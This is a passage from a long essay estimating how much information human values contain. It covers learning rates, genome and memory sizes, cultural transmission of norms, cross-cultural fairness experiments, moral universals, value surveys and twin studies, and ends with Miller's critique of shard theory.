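The main criticism is that this leaves out most of what a nervous system does. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit doesn't apply to the unconscious control of movement, which they say engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information (reported in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would make the rate vastly higher, but that he found the case for conscious tasks and memories convincing. The signals that steady someone on a staircase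 rarely leave a lasting preference, so this objection matters less for values than for the brain as a whole.

Unconscious learning is a more serious problem, because people can acquire a taste or a prejudice without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply that such learning may involve very little information. They cite an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning that range takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But the angle of some stripes is unusually simple to learn, and a child's unspoken impressions of dozens of relatives could contain much more information.

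### The lifetime sums

Ten bits per second for 16 hours a day comes to 576,000 bits a day. Over 18 years that is about 3.8 billion bits, or 470 megabytes. At 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, the 18-year total would be 2.4 gigabytes. Even 100 years at ten bits per second without sleep would add up to less than 4 gigabytes.

| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.6 megabytes |
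| Constrained DNA | 60 to 85 megabytes |
| Long-term memory (Landauer) | 125 megabytes |
| 18 waking years at ten bits per second (from Zheng and Meister's rate) | 470 megabytes |
| Storage capacity of the brain's synapses | 59 terabytes |
| 18 waking years of input to the senses | 47 petabytes |

Landauer's figure is about twice the size of the constrained DNA, and the 18-year total is six to eight times its size. Given how rough all these figures are, they are fairly close. The genome's full capacity, about 780 megabytes, is larger than either learning total.

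The genome is about a thousandth of one percent the size of the brain's 59 terabytes of synaptic storage, but it isn't small compared with what people seem to remember. This undermines the common argument that experience must supply nearly everything because the genome is so much smaller than the brain. It doesn't mean that genes and experience contribute equally to what people want, since much of the DNA builds other organs and much of what people remember has nothing to do with values.

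### Why the other figures are so large

The synapse figure starts from a measurement by Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They compared 17 pairs of synapses in rat hippocampus, each pair formed where one nerve fibre connects twice to the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference between them indicates how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. Size is a good guide to strength, and the two synapses in a pair were nearly the same size. Sizes across the sample varied by a factor of 60, so with such small differences within pairs, a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. If all 10¹⁴ or so synapses in a human brain are like these few from rats, they could hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits.

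That is the amount of information an outside observer could read by inspecting every synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes this from the amount a network of neurons can store and retrieve through its own activity. Many settings of the synapses would also produce a brain that doesn't work, and some different settings would produce the same behavior. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain can store memories very inefficiently because it has so much spare capacity.

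Lasting memories may not be stored in synapses. Cook (2026) gives reasons for doubt in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. For example, most of the small spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, and fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook's suggestion that the machinery for reading DNA stores memories is speculative. If he is right, counting synapses is the wrong way to estimate how much a person learns, but estimates based on memory tests would be unaffected, because they don't depend on where the brain stores memories.

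Sensory input is larger still. Zheng and Meister calculate that the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second; the table uses one billion. The retina compresses the signal before it reaches the brain, and Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about ten million bits per second for the optic nerve. Even at that rate, one eye would send 470 terabytes in 18 years, a million times the total at ten bits per second.

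Most of that stream is repetition. A boy who eats breakfast in the same kitchen every day receives many bits each morning, but after the first week he learns almost nothing new about the kitchen. Much of the rest, such as the exact flicker of light on a spoon, doesn't affect what he does. He notices only a little of what remains and forgets most of that.

A description of someone's values needs to account only for what the person retains, since an experience that leaves no trace can't affect what they want later. The lifetime total at ten bits per second is a rough upper limit on what they could have learned by paying attention. The sensory total would matter only for working out a person's values by replaying their whole life, as in the full sum of genome, environment and chance. No known estimate of human learning comes near the capacity of the synapses.

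### How much of it concerns values

None of these studies measured what share of learned information concerns values. The rough estimate below uses Mollica and Piantadosi's method of multiplying the number of items by the bits per item, but its numbers of people, norms and tastes are assumptions.

Suppose a woman knows 1,000 people. It takes 33 bits to pick each one out of the world's population, and another 20 to record ten attitudes toward them, such as trust, affection and envy, at four levels each. Four levels is a guess based on how well people remember the frequency of words. Suppose she also follows 5,000 norms, such as that guests take off their shoes. Describing each norm with three concepts out of 40,000 takes 46 bits, and four more can record how strongly she feels about it. Finally, suppose she rates 20,000 foods, songs, places and other things at two bits each.

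The second column of figures adds what she knows about the things she values. The estimates are 10,000 bits for each person, the 12 million bits of word meanings for the norms, and 300 bits for each of the 20,000 other things.

| What she has learned | Attitudes alone | With knowledge of what she values |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 53,000 bits | 10.1 million bits |
| 5,000 norms | 250,000 bits | 12.3 million bits |
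| 20,000 tastes | 40,000 bits | 6.0 million bits |
| Total | 43 kilobytes | 3.5 megabytes |

The second total is about 80 times the first. Giving her ten times as many norms would raise the first total only to about 320 kilobytes. If she has learned Landauer's 10⁹ bits, her values make up 0.03 percent of that by the first total and nearly 3 percent by the second.

Both totals could be too high or too low. A good description would be shorter than the list, because someone who loves one folk song probably loves others, and a few general principles may imply hundreds of norms. Innate drives also predict some of her ratings, such as a liking for sugar. But a four-level rating can't capture how attitudes depend on circumstances. For example, she may trust her brother with her children but not with her car.

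The boundary between valuing something and knowing about it is blurry. Suppose a woman wants her roses to thrive and believes they need pruning in spring. If she learned that the belief was wrong, she would prune at another time but still want the roses to thrive, so the belief isn't part of what she values. Her loyalty to an old friend is harder to classify. It may rest on her memory of how he helped her through an illness, and if she learned that someone else had helped her, she might stop feeling loyal to him.

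A description of her values written for her sister would need little more than her attitudes, because her sister already knows the friend, the garden and the rule about shoes. A stranger from a distant country would need much of that background as well.

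## How culture adds to what people value

The woman and her sister both know that guests take off their shoes, because they grew up among people who did this and who noticed when somebody didn't. The rule is part of transmitted culture, which means the beliefs, norms and practices that people acquire from others.

Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, call the "transmission" of culture a metaphor, because an idea can't pass directly from one mind to another. One person says or does something, and another works out what it means. They also distinguish a norm from a common habit, because with a norm, people believe that others expect the behavior and will think less of anyone who doesn't comply.

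### How norms pass from person to person

Many models of cultural change assume that people copy the most successful person they know, or whatever most others do. Copying the majority can turn a small difference between communities into a large one. Suppose that 60 percent of adults in a village share their catch, and that each young person watches three adults and does what at least two of them do. If a fraction *p* of one generation follows the norm, the fraction in the next is

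3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Over five generations, the norm spreads from 60 percent of the village to 65, 72, 80, 90 and then 97 percent. In a village that starts at 40 percent, it falls to 3 percent over the same period. If each person copied one adult at random, the norm would, on average, stay at 60 percent in the first village and 40 percent in the second.

Nettle and Heintz doubt that people copy so uncritically. They think people also judge whether an idea is plausible, whether the speaker is competent and honest, and whether going along suits their own goals.

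Teaching also differs from place to place. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, interviewed 66 adults in two villages in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. BaYaka expect anyone who has food to share it with whoever asks. Bandongo treat food as family property and owe shares to particular relatives. Asked how they had learned to share within their own group, 63 percent of Bandongo mentioned instruction, while 77 percent of BaYaka said they had watched and imitated others. Rules with more conditions, like those of the Bandongo, may need more explaining. The adults may also have misremembered how they learned. No BaYaka adult mentioned carrying plates of food to other households as a child, although the researchers saw children doing this every evening.

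People enforce norms too. BaYaka adults mock selfishness in satirical performances, and Bandongo families that have much more than others risk accusations of witchcraft. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) reports on 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. In all six, children began to punish selfishness toward others in middle childhood.

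Someone who shares only to avoid gossip has learned that the neighbours gossip about people who don't share. Sharing becomes a learned value when the person wants to do it for its own sake, which psychologists call internalising the norm. In *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) cite experiments in which children imitated generous or selfish people they had watched. The effect sometimes lasted for months, and the children used the standards they had learned to judge and punish others.

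### How a society comes to know more than its members

Boyd and Richerson argue in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that most of a culture's complex parts build up in small steps that make little difference alone. For example, the ship's compass began with Chinese diviners, who placed magnetic spoons on smooth surfaces. Chinese sailors later floated magnetised needles on water, then mounted them on pins. Europeans added a card marked with 32 directions, and later makers learned to cancel the ship's own magnetism.

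Religions can grow in the same way. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, combined frontier Protestantism with Masonry, divining for treasure, and polygamy. Boyd and Richerson consider Smith a great innovator, even though he borrowed much more than he invented.

Without this inheritance, people can be helpless. *Cultural evolution* (2015) describes a group of outsiders who managed to feed themselves only by stealing from Aboriginal foragers and eating each other. Aboriginal people had lived in that region for at least 35,000 years.

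A society can store more than any one member knows. As a toy example, suppose a community has 500 adults who each remember 125 megabytes, Landauer's estimate. If 99 percent of what each adult knows is common to all and the other 1 percent is unique to that person, each adds 1.25 megabytes to the common stock. Together they hold about 750 megabytes, six times as much as any one of them. Norms are only part of this knowledge, but some may depend on a single person, such as an elder who alone remembers how to settle a certain kind of inheritance dispute.

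Boyd and Richerson argue that people who accept most local customs as sensible will sometimes accept harmful ones, and that no change to human psychology could remove this risk entirely without also losing the benefits of learning from others.

### Games in 15 small-scale societies

Before Henrich and colleagues' study, nearly all experiments on fairness had used university students, who behave similarly around the world. Twelve field researchers therefore ran the experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers.

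In the main experiment, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any amount, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. In the study, 564 pairs played the game once for at least a day's wages, without knowing who their partners were.

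Average offers in industrialised societies are usually 40 to 50 percent. In the 15 societies they ranged from about 25 to 57 percent, and no society behaved completely selfishly. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, many of them low, while the Hadza of Tanzania rejected 13 of 55.

The researchers ranked the societies on how much their livelihoods depend on cooperation outside the family (*C*) and on market integration (*M*), which combined buying and selling with settlement size and political complexity. Their statistical fit gives

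average offer in percent ≈ 26.1 + 2.1*C* + 1.2*M*.

The table applies this formula to eight of the societies.

| Society | *C* | *M* | Predicted offer | Actual offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera whale hunters, Indonesia | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |
| Aché, Paraguay | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Orma, Kenya | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Achuar, Ecuador | 1 | 2.5 | 31% | 43% |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 1 | 2.75 | 32% | 37% |
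| Hadza, Tanzania | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |

Together the two rankings account for 47 percent of the variation between societies. But the researchers based the rankings on their own judgement, and the correlation doesn't show whether markets make people more generous or generous people trade more. Within societies, people who were more involved in markets did not consistently offer more.

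Local customs explain some of the oddest results. In the ultimatum game, the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often offered more than half, and their partners often refused. In their villages, accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at an awkward time. The Orma compared another game, in which players contribute to a common fund, to the *harambee*, their collection for projects such as schools. Richer Orma gave more in that game, as they are expected to in a *harambee*, but not in the ultimatum game. They seem to have followed a specific rule rather than been more generous in general.

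A third game, the dictator game, removes the fear of rejection, because the second player must accept whatever the first gives. Average gifts fell from 33 to 20 percent among the Hadza and from 37 to 32 percent among the Tsimane. Most of the giving continued without the threat of rejection, which suggests people had internalised a norm. But the experimenters knew who had given what, so some players may have wanted to impress them.

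Lew-Levy and colleagues cite a warning that games with anonymous partners are less valid among people who have little contact with markets and rarely deal with strangers. If that is right, part of the correlation with market integration may reflect how people understood the games.

### When children take on local norms

In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) studied children and adults in eight societies. People's judgments about the correct norm in their society predicted how its adults behaved toward others. Children's responsiveness to unfamiliar norms developed similarly in all eight societies. It emerged in middle childhood, when differences between the societies also appeared. The results fit the idea that children in different societies share an ability to learn norms and use it to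 learn the norms of their own society.

Other experiments also suggest that children this age follow norms. Lew-Levy and colleagues describe one in which German children aged six to nine could share a reward or keep it. The children shared more often when an adult told them to share as they thought they should than when the adult told them to share as they wished, so they evidently knew a norm that they didn't always want to follow.

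Random assignment gives stronger evidence that upbringing can change preferences. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* cites a study in which children randomly assigned to a preschool had more egalitarian preferences years later. But preschool changes many things at once, so the norms taught there may not be the whole cause.

The age at which children finish learning a norm is harder to measure. In the Congo villages, 179 children and adults chose whether to keep two candies or give one of them to another person. Lew-Levy and colleagues estimated that children reached adult levels of sharing between 11.5 and 13.3 years, depending on the group and the recipient, but the uncertainty ranges run from about 5 to 20. The age is hard to determine because sharing hardly changed between infancy and adulthood. In the model, the estimated rate of sharing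 was 42 percent for infants and between 36 and 45 percent for adults.

### Changes too fast for genes

In the 1780s Britain ran one of the world's largest slave trades. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Over a longer period, many societies have also come to condemn public torture and to give women more legal rights.

Natural selection can't work that quickly. Suppose a gene variant made people oppose slavery, and its carriers had 10 percent more surviving children than everyone else, which would be very strong selection. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers would grow by 10 percent per generation. Carriers would need about 46 generations, or more than 1,100 years, to go from 10 to 90 percent of the population, because the ratio would have to increase 81-fold. After two generations, they would make up only about 12 percent.

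Lew-Levy and colleagues documented a change in everyday norms rather than in laws, which can change without people's values changing. They interviewed 13 groups of five adults about the past. BaYaka once lived in the forest full-time. They brought meat and honey to particular Bandongo families, whom they treated as kin, in return for goods such as manioc and metal tools. Most BaYaka now live in the villages at least part of the time, and some were forced to settle there. A taboo on marriage between the two groups has broken down, and sharing has become more like payment for goods and labour.

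People may remember the past as more harmonious than it was. They also began using money, trading wild meat and living side by side around the time the new norms appeared. Genetic change can't explain the shift, but people could have learned the new norms from one another, or each person could have reacted separately to the new conditions.

### The jukebox argument

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, use the term evoked culture for differences between groups that arise because a shared psychology responds to different local conditions. They imagine identical jukeboxes whose location determines which record they play. Every jukebox in Brazil would play one tune and every jukebox in England another, even though no tune had passed from one jukebox to the next. Nettle (2009), in *Beyond nature versus culture*, compares evoked culture to a grasshopper species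 whose members grow up green on grass and dark on burnt ground.

Whether a norm is evoked or transmitted affects how many bits come from a person's surroundings. If it is evoked, its content comes from the genome, and local conditions only select it. Similarly, a jukebox with 1,000 records needs only ten bits from outside to select one, because the music is already stored inside. If the norm is transmitted, its content comes from other people and can amount to many more bits.

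Nettle and Heintz point out that Tooby and Cosmides called the jukebox an unrealistically extreme thought experiment. ProSocial World's *Developing the field site concept for the study of cultural evolution* describes a debate with Joseph Henrich in which Cosmides still argued that much of culture's content is evoked. Not all of it can be, because, as Nettle explains, selection could not have built in a menu of every possible carpet design or belief about the supernatural.

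A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Innate psychology may favour some ideas over others and fill in details that nobody teaches. Boyd and Richerson describe the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's work among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon, who believe in malevolent ghosts. Once children learn that ghosts have minds, nobody needs to tell them that ghosts can see or want things, because they already understand what having a mind involves.

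Across societies, food taboos overwhelmingly concern meat and other animal products, and rarely fruit. Nettle suggests that because bad meat can cause a lasting infection, it is safer to accept other people's warnings than to experiment. Norms that oppose a strong drive may spread less easily. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, failed to recruit enough followers, though they also had no children to raise in the faith.

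### How to tell evoked from transmitted culture

People in societies with unreliable food tend to find heavier bodies attractive, and so do poorer people within Western societies. One way to test whether this is an evoked response is to change people's conditions and see whether their preferences change at once. Nettle describes an experiment by Nelson and Morrison in which male students preferred heavier bodies when they were hungry than they did after a meal. Making them feel short of money had a similar effect. These results support an evoked response, but they don't show how much of the difference between societies comes from hunger.

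Another test compares neighbours who live under the same conditions. The Achuar and Quichua in Henrich and colleagues' study live in the same part of Ecuador, often intermarry, and have almost identical rankings for markets and cooperation. The formula predicts offers of 31 percent from both groups, but the Achuar offered 43 percent and the Quichua 25. The researchers paired players from the two groups at random, so both faced the same chance of rejection. The difference looks like transmitted culture, but each group had only about 15 proposers.

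Timing also helps distinguish evoked preferences from transmitted ones, since an evoked preference should change soon after conditions do, while a transmitted one can outlast its cause. Nettle notes that taboos on meat can persist for hundreds of years after any health benefit has gone. Migrants could provide a similar test, since they should keep a transmitted norm for a while after moving and perhaps pass it on to their children.

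Some results could come from either evoked or transmitted culture. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 percent on average, compared with 27 percent in the smaller camps, although people often move between camps. Living among more people might evoke generosity, or the Hadza might have learned a norm of sharing more in a big camp. Nettle and Heintz think that most culture is both evoked and transmitted. Language, for example, relies on abilities that every child has, but whether a child speaks Mandarin or Swahili depends on the people nearby.

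### Whether genes are the right "generators"

Some AI alignment researchers distinguish human values from the generators of those values. In one version, the generators are tens or hundreds of innate parts that produce values from data about the world, each part about as complex as a crude face detector. If people could identify these generators, they could then give an AI the kind of data that humans get, and it should arrive at similar values.

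One objection to treating genes alone as the generator of values is that Stone Age foragers had much the same genes as people today. The genetic changes of the last 10,000 years would fill only a few kilobytes, and there is no evidence that they account for modern views on slavery. If the genes are the same, the differences in values must come from what people experienced and learned.

This is compatible with the proposal, which already includes data from the world, but it makes the choice of data crucial, because the same generators would presumably produce Stone Age values from a Stone Age childhood. Much of the data also comes from earlier generations, whose norms shape what children see and hear. A parliament or a tradition of moral argument can produce new norms, so it could also count as a generator.

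Which generators to include depends on the question. An account of what people in almost any society would care about can start with the genes they share, but explaining why the Achuar offer more than the Quichua requires the history of both groups.

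## What people share and where they differ

A person shares some values with almost everyone and others with most people in the same society, while some are particular to that person. Studies that divide values up in this way measure how much people vary, which is a poor guide to where their values came from. They therefore don't show that the first group comes from the genome, the second from culture and the third from upbringing and luck.

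### Lists of universals

The anthropologist Donald Brown published the best-known list of features common to all societies in his 1991 book *Human Universals*. The moral ideas he counts as universal include reciprocity, generosity, empathy, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, object that the book's entries are hypotheses rather than evidence because it provides no data.

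A list like Brown's is also very short for what it seems to cover. If each of 400 entries were a single word from a vocabulary of 40,000, the list would take about 6,100 bits, less than a kilobyte. But it would be useful only to a reader who already knew what people mean by words like "hospitality".

### Seven rules in 60 societies

Curry and his co-authors set out to collect the missing data. They think morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and they predicted that every society would approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

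They tested this on a sample of 60 societies from an archive of ethnographies, chosen to represent all regions of the world. They found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. This gave 962 moral judgments, of which 961 were favorable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk valued respect for property.

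The lack of counterexamples is impressive, but it is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. The evidence about property came from 54 societies, and the evidence about fairness from only nine. Even if 28 percent of all societies disapproved of dividing disputed resources, a random sample of nine would still have a one in 20 chance of including none of them. For property, with its larger sample, that 28 percent falls to 5 percent. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to show more of the seven rules, so some rules probably seem absent only because ethnographers didn't write about them.

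*Moral universals* (2024) used a computer to extend the test to 256 societies. Alfano, Cheong and Curry compiled lists of words associated with each rule, such as "birthright" for property and "split the difference" for fairness, and counted how often the words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They then used the earlier results to predict which paragraphs a human reader would have marked.

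| Rule | 60 societies, read by people | The same 60, by word count | All 256, by word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the word count adds generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The word counts are too high. For family values, the program picked out 579 paragraphs, compared with 138 found by human readers. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the error is probably similar in the 196 new societies, so the rules are about as common there as in the original 60.

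Alfano and colleagues also found awkward cases in their spot checks. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses as a sign of self-reliance. The researchers interpret such cases as one moral value outweighing another. This is plausible for the thefts, which people admired as daring, but less convincing for the !Kung, who seem to have had no ideal of bravery in battle.

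### The same heading with different rules under it

Two societies can both value property and still disagree widely about the rules of ownership. Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation in who could own things (men, women, children or chiefs) and in what they could own, which in some places included other people. A society that keeps slaves and one that bans slavery would therefore both count as respecting property.

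Fairness has the same problem. The researchers counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, not general praise for sharing. An independent reader who included sharing agreed with them so rarely that the two sides had to discuss the cases and settle on a common reading. Even the researchers' narrow definition covers several rules. The Kapauku of New Guinea had an ideal of "half-half", while Greek villagers drew lots because they didn't trust anyone to be impartial. A merit rule, which gives most to whoever worked hardest, would count too.

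Societies also ranked the rules differently. Some seemed to put family before the group, while others put the group first. Some placed an overwhelming duty on people to take revenge, while others expected them to give it up for the sake of peace.

Picking one of the seven headings takes less than three bits. If a society had 100 rules about property, and each took 50 bits to describe, as in the earlier estimate of what one woman has learned, the rules would take 5,000 bits. The universal heading would supply almost none of those bits, although knowing that a society respected property would exclude some possible rules.

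### Ten values in surveys

Surveys can measure how strongly people hold a value, which the ethnographies rarely record. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a questionnaire in which people rate dozens of values, such as equality and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he groups these values into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security.

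Schwartz arranges the ten types of values in a circle. Neighbouring types are easy to pursue together, while opposite ones conflict. Someone who rates wealth and authority highly, for example, tends to rate equality lower. He tested the theory on 97 samples from 44 countries. Schwartz and other psychologists later found broadly the same structure in children aged 7 to 11 in six countries.

A common structure doesn't imply common priorities, since people could agree about which values conflict and still prioritize opposing ones. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, therefore compared priorities directly, using three sets of surveys that measured values in different ways. The largest covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. Priorities were more alike than different across countries, and most of the variation was between people in the same country. Nearly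 everywhere, people gave high ratings to values connected with independence, close relationships and competence. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that people share within countries but not between them.

Fischer and Schwartz conclude that these results refute strong claims that culture determines values. The results do refute the idea that the citizens of each country share their own distinct set of priorities. But the survey questions are abstract, and people who rate "honouring parents" highly may disagree about whether it means living with one's parents, obeying them or phoning once a week. The surveys could therefore miss many of the differences an anthropologist would notice.

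### How much variation lies between groups

Biologists have a standard measure of how different two populations are, called the fixation index or *F*ST. An interview in Nautilus illustrates it with eye colour. If everyone in one population has blue eyes and everyone in the other has brown, all of the variation is between the populations and the index is 1. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, apply it to culture by treating survey questions as genes and the possible answers as variants of those genes. For two groups of equal size,

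*F* = (*H*ₜ − *H*ᵍ)/*H*ₜ,

where *H*ₜ is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and *H*ᵍ is the chance that two people from the same group do.

Suppose we ask people in two villages whether guests should take off their shoes. Two-thirds say yes in one village and one-third in the other. Two people from the same village will disagree about 44 percent of the time (4/9), and two people drawn from the combined population will disagree 50 percent of the time. The index is therefore (0.5 − 0.444)/0.5, or 0.11. If both villages were evenly split, it would be 0.

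With an index of 0.11, knowing which village someone comes from helps only a little in predicting their answer, reducing the uncertainty from one bit to 0.92 bits. But the majorities in the two villages hold opposite views, so if each village voted on a rule about shoes, they would adopt opposite rules.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring countries using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. Their index of difference between neighbours averaged about 0.08 for culture and about 0.005 for genes. On a yes-or-no question, 0.08 corresponds to 64 percent of people answering yes in one country and 36 percent in the other, while 0.005 corresponds to 53.5 and 46.5 percent. Migration helps explain the gap, because migrants pass on their genes, but they or their children often adopt the customs of their new home.

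Muthukrishna and colleagues extended the comparison to 80 countries and 170,247 people, measuring each country's cultural distance from the United States and from China. Genetic distance can be a very poor guide to cultural distance. Hong Kong is genetically about 40 times closer to China than to Britain, but after a century of British rule it is culturally similar to both. Averages can also be misleading, since Brazil and Turkey have almost the same score on a well-known scale of individualism, but beliefs and values vary much more within Brazil.

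The index depends on which groups and questions researchers choose. Within countries, only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in World Values Survey answers lies between ethnic groups. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports far larger differences among four herding peoples in northern Kenya, with indices from 0.087 to 0.215. Between clans and territorial sections within those peoples, the index was at most 0.058. The World Values Survey covers general attitudes, whereas Handley and Mathew asked about 49 specific norms of herding life, including rules for raiding. Specific questions probably reveal more of what culture adds.

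These differences affected whom people thought they should help. The researchers described situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger, and varied the stranger's group. As the index between two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that people would endorse the cooperative choice fell by almost half.

Survey answers alone can't explain why groups differ because, as Muthukrishna and colleagues point out, they reflect a person's genes and individual experience as well as their culture. Between 1981 and 2022, the values of 76 national cultures moved apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause.

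### Twin studies

Most variation in values is between people who live in the same society. Researchers usually study its causes by comparing identical twins, who have nearly the same genome, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population that is statistically associated with genetic differences. If both kinds of twin have equally similar surroundings, a simple estimate is

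heritability = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ᶠ),

where *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*ᶠ is the correlation between fraternal twins.

Koenig, McGue and colleagues (2005) asked 273 pairs of adult male twins how religious they were. The correlation was 0.62 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 40 percent. In a fuller model, heritability was 44 percent, and surroundings the twins shared as children accounted for another 18 percent of the variation. When the men recalled how religious they had been as adolescents, heritability was only 12 percent and shared surroundings accounted for 56 percent.

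Political attitudes show a similar pattern. Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) estimated that the heritability of an overall conservatism score among American twins was 43 percent. The heritability of party identification was only 14 percent, and the twins' shared environment accounted for 41 percent of the variation. Hatemi and colleagues (2014) combined data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and found genetic influence on every measure of ideology except a question that used the words "left" and "right". Genes seem to influence a person's general political outlook more than the local label they choose for it.

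Twin studies can overestimate or underestimate heritability. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the estimate is too high. If people marry partners with similar politics, the estimate is too low, because fraternal twins then share more of the relevant genes than the formula assumes.

### Estimates from DNA

Researchers can now check these results by measuring DNA directly. Benjamin and colleagues (2012) looked at whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA had more similar economic and political preferences. Common genetic variants could in principle account for about half of the heritability estimated by twin and family studies, which supports the claim that genes matter. Rare variants may account for some of the other half, and the twin estimates may be too high.

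Individual genetic variants have tiny effects. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019) studied willingness to take risks in more than a million people and found 99 regions of the genome linked to it. A score that combined variants from across the genome predicted only about 1.6 percent of the differences between people in that willingness.

Such scores partly reflect influences other than the direct effects of a person's own genes. Parents provide a home as well as genes, so a variant may predict a child's outcome because it affected the parents. Which variants each sibling inherits from their shared parents is random, so comparing siblings removes most of this problem. When Howe and colleagues (2022) compared about 178,000 siblings, the estimated genetic effects on education and depressive symptoms shrank considerably, while those on height changed little. Estimated genetic effects on values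 may also shrink in such comparisons, as those on education did.

### Miller's case against learned values

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used this kind of evidence to criticize shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. The theory holds that the genome supplies only crude reward circuits, and that people's values grow out of what those circuits reward during their lives. Miller calls this a relatively "blank slate" view.

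Miller's main evidence is that every reliably measurable behavioral trait that varies between people seems to be at least somewhat heritable. A 2015 review of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49 percent and little effect of the family environment. Miller lists political, religious and moral attitudes among the heritable traits.

Miller also notes that heritability often rises with age. The heritability of intelligence, for example, goes from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. If genes only set up a few rewards before birth, Miller argues, heritability should fall as experience accumulates. Genes also affect differences in behaviors that appear long after birth, such as how people vote, invest and raise children. Finally, Miller cites brain scans in which genetic differences are associated with the structure of the whole cortex,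 including the parts that, according to shard theory, start out largely random.

Several readers replied that heritability can't support these conclusions. One of them thought human values probably are largely genetic but said heritability didn't show it. Miller asked what other measure of genetic influence the critics would prefer, and that reader had none to suggest.

If people learn their values from innate rewards that vary in strength from person to person, differences in their values should be heritable. Suppose that children come to like parties only by going to them, and that each party adds one unit of liking for Anna and two for Ben, because of a genetic difference in how rewarding they find company. After 100 parties, Anna's liking is 100 and Ben's is 200. If all children go to about the same number of parties, nearly all the differences between them will be associated with genes,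 although none of them was born liking parties. The gap also grows with age. It will grow faster if Ben starts to seek out parties and Anna starts to avoid them, and that effect would also be counted as genetic in a twin study.

Culture could still have a large effect on values even though the family environment has a small one. A twin study in one country compares families that mostly share a language, a legal system and many norms. Whatever all the families share can't explain differences between them, so the study can't measure its effect. For example, a twin study only among the Achuar of Ecuador couldn't explain why they make higher offers in economic games than the neighbouring Quichua.

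Miller also argues against Turner's claim that the genome can't locate learned concepts in the brain. By that logic, Miller says, the genome couldn't build a heart or a retina either, because it can't inspect the finished organ. But a heart forms in a predictable place from predictable cells, and Turner's point was that a learned concept does not.

Miller's evidence rules out one version of the theory, in which everyone has identical reward circuits and people differ only because of their experiences. The brain scans also suggest that genes influence details of the cortex as well as a few general settings, although a heritable difference in a region's thickness or wiring isn't a preference for anything in particular.

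### Why two legs are hardly heritable

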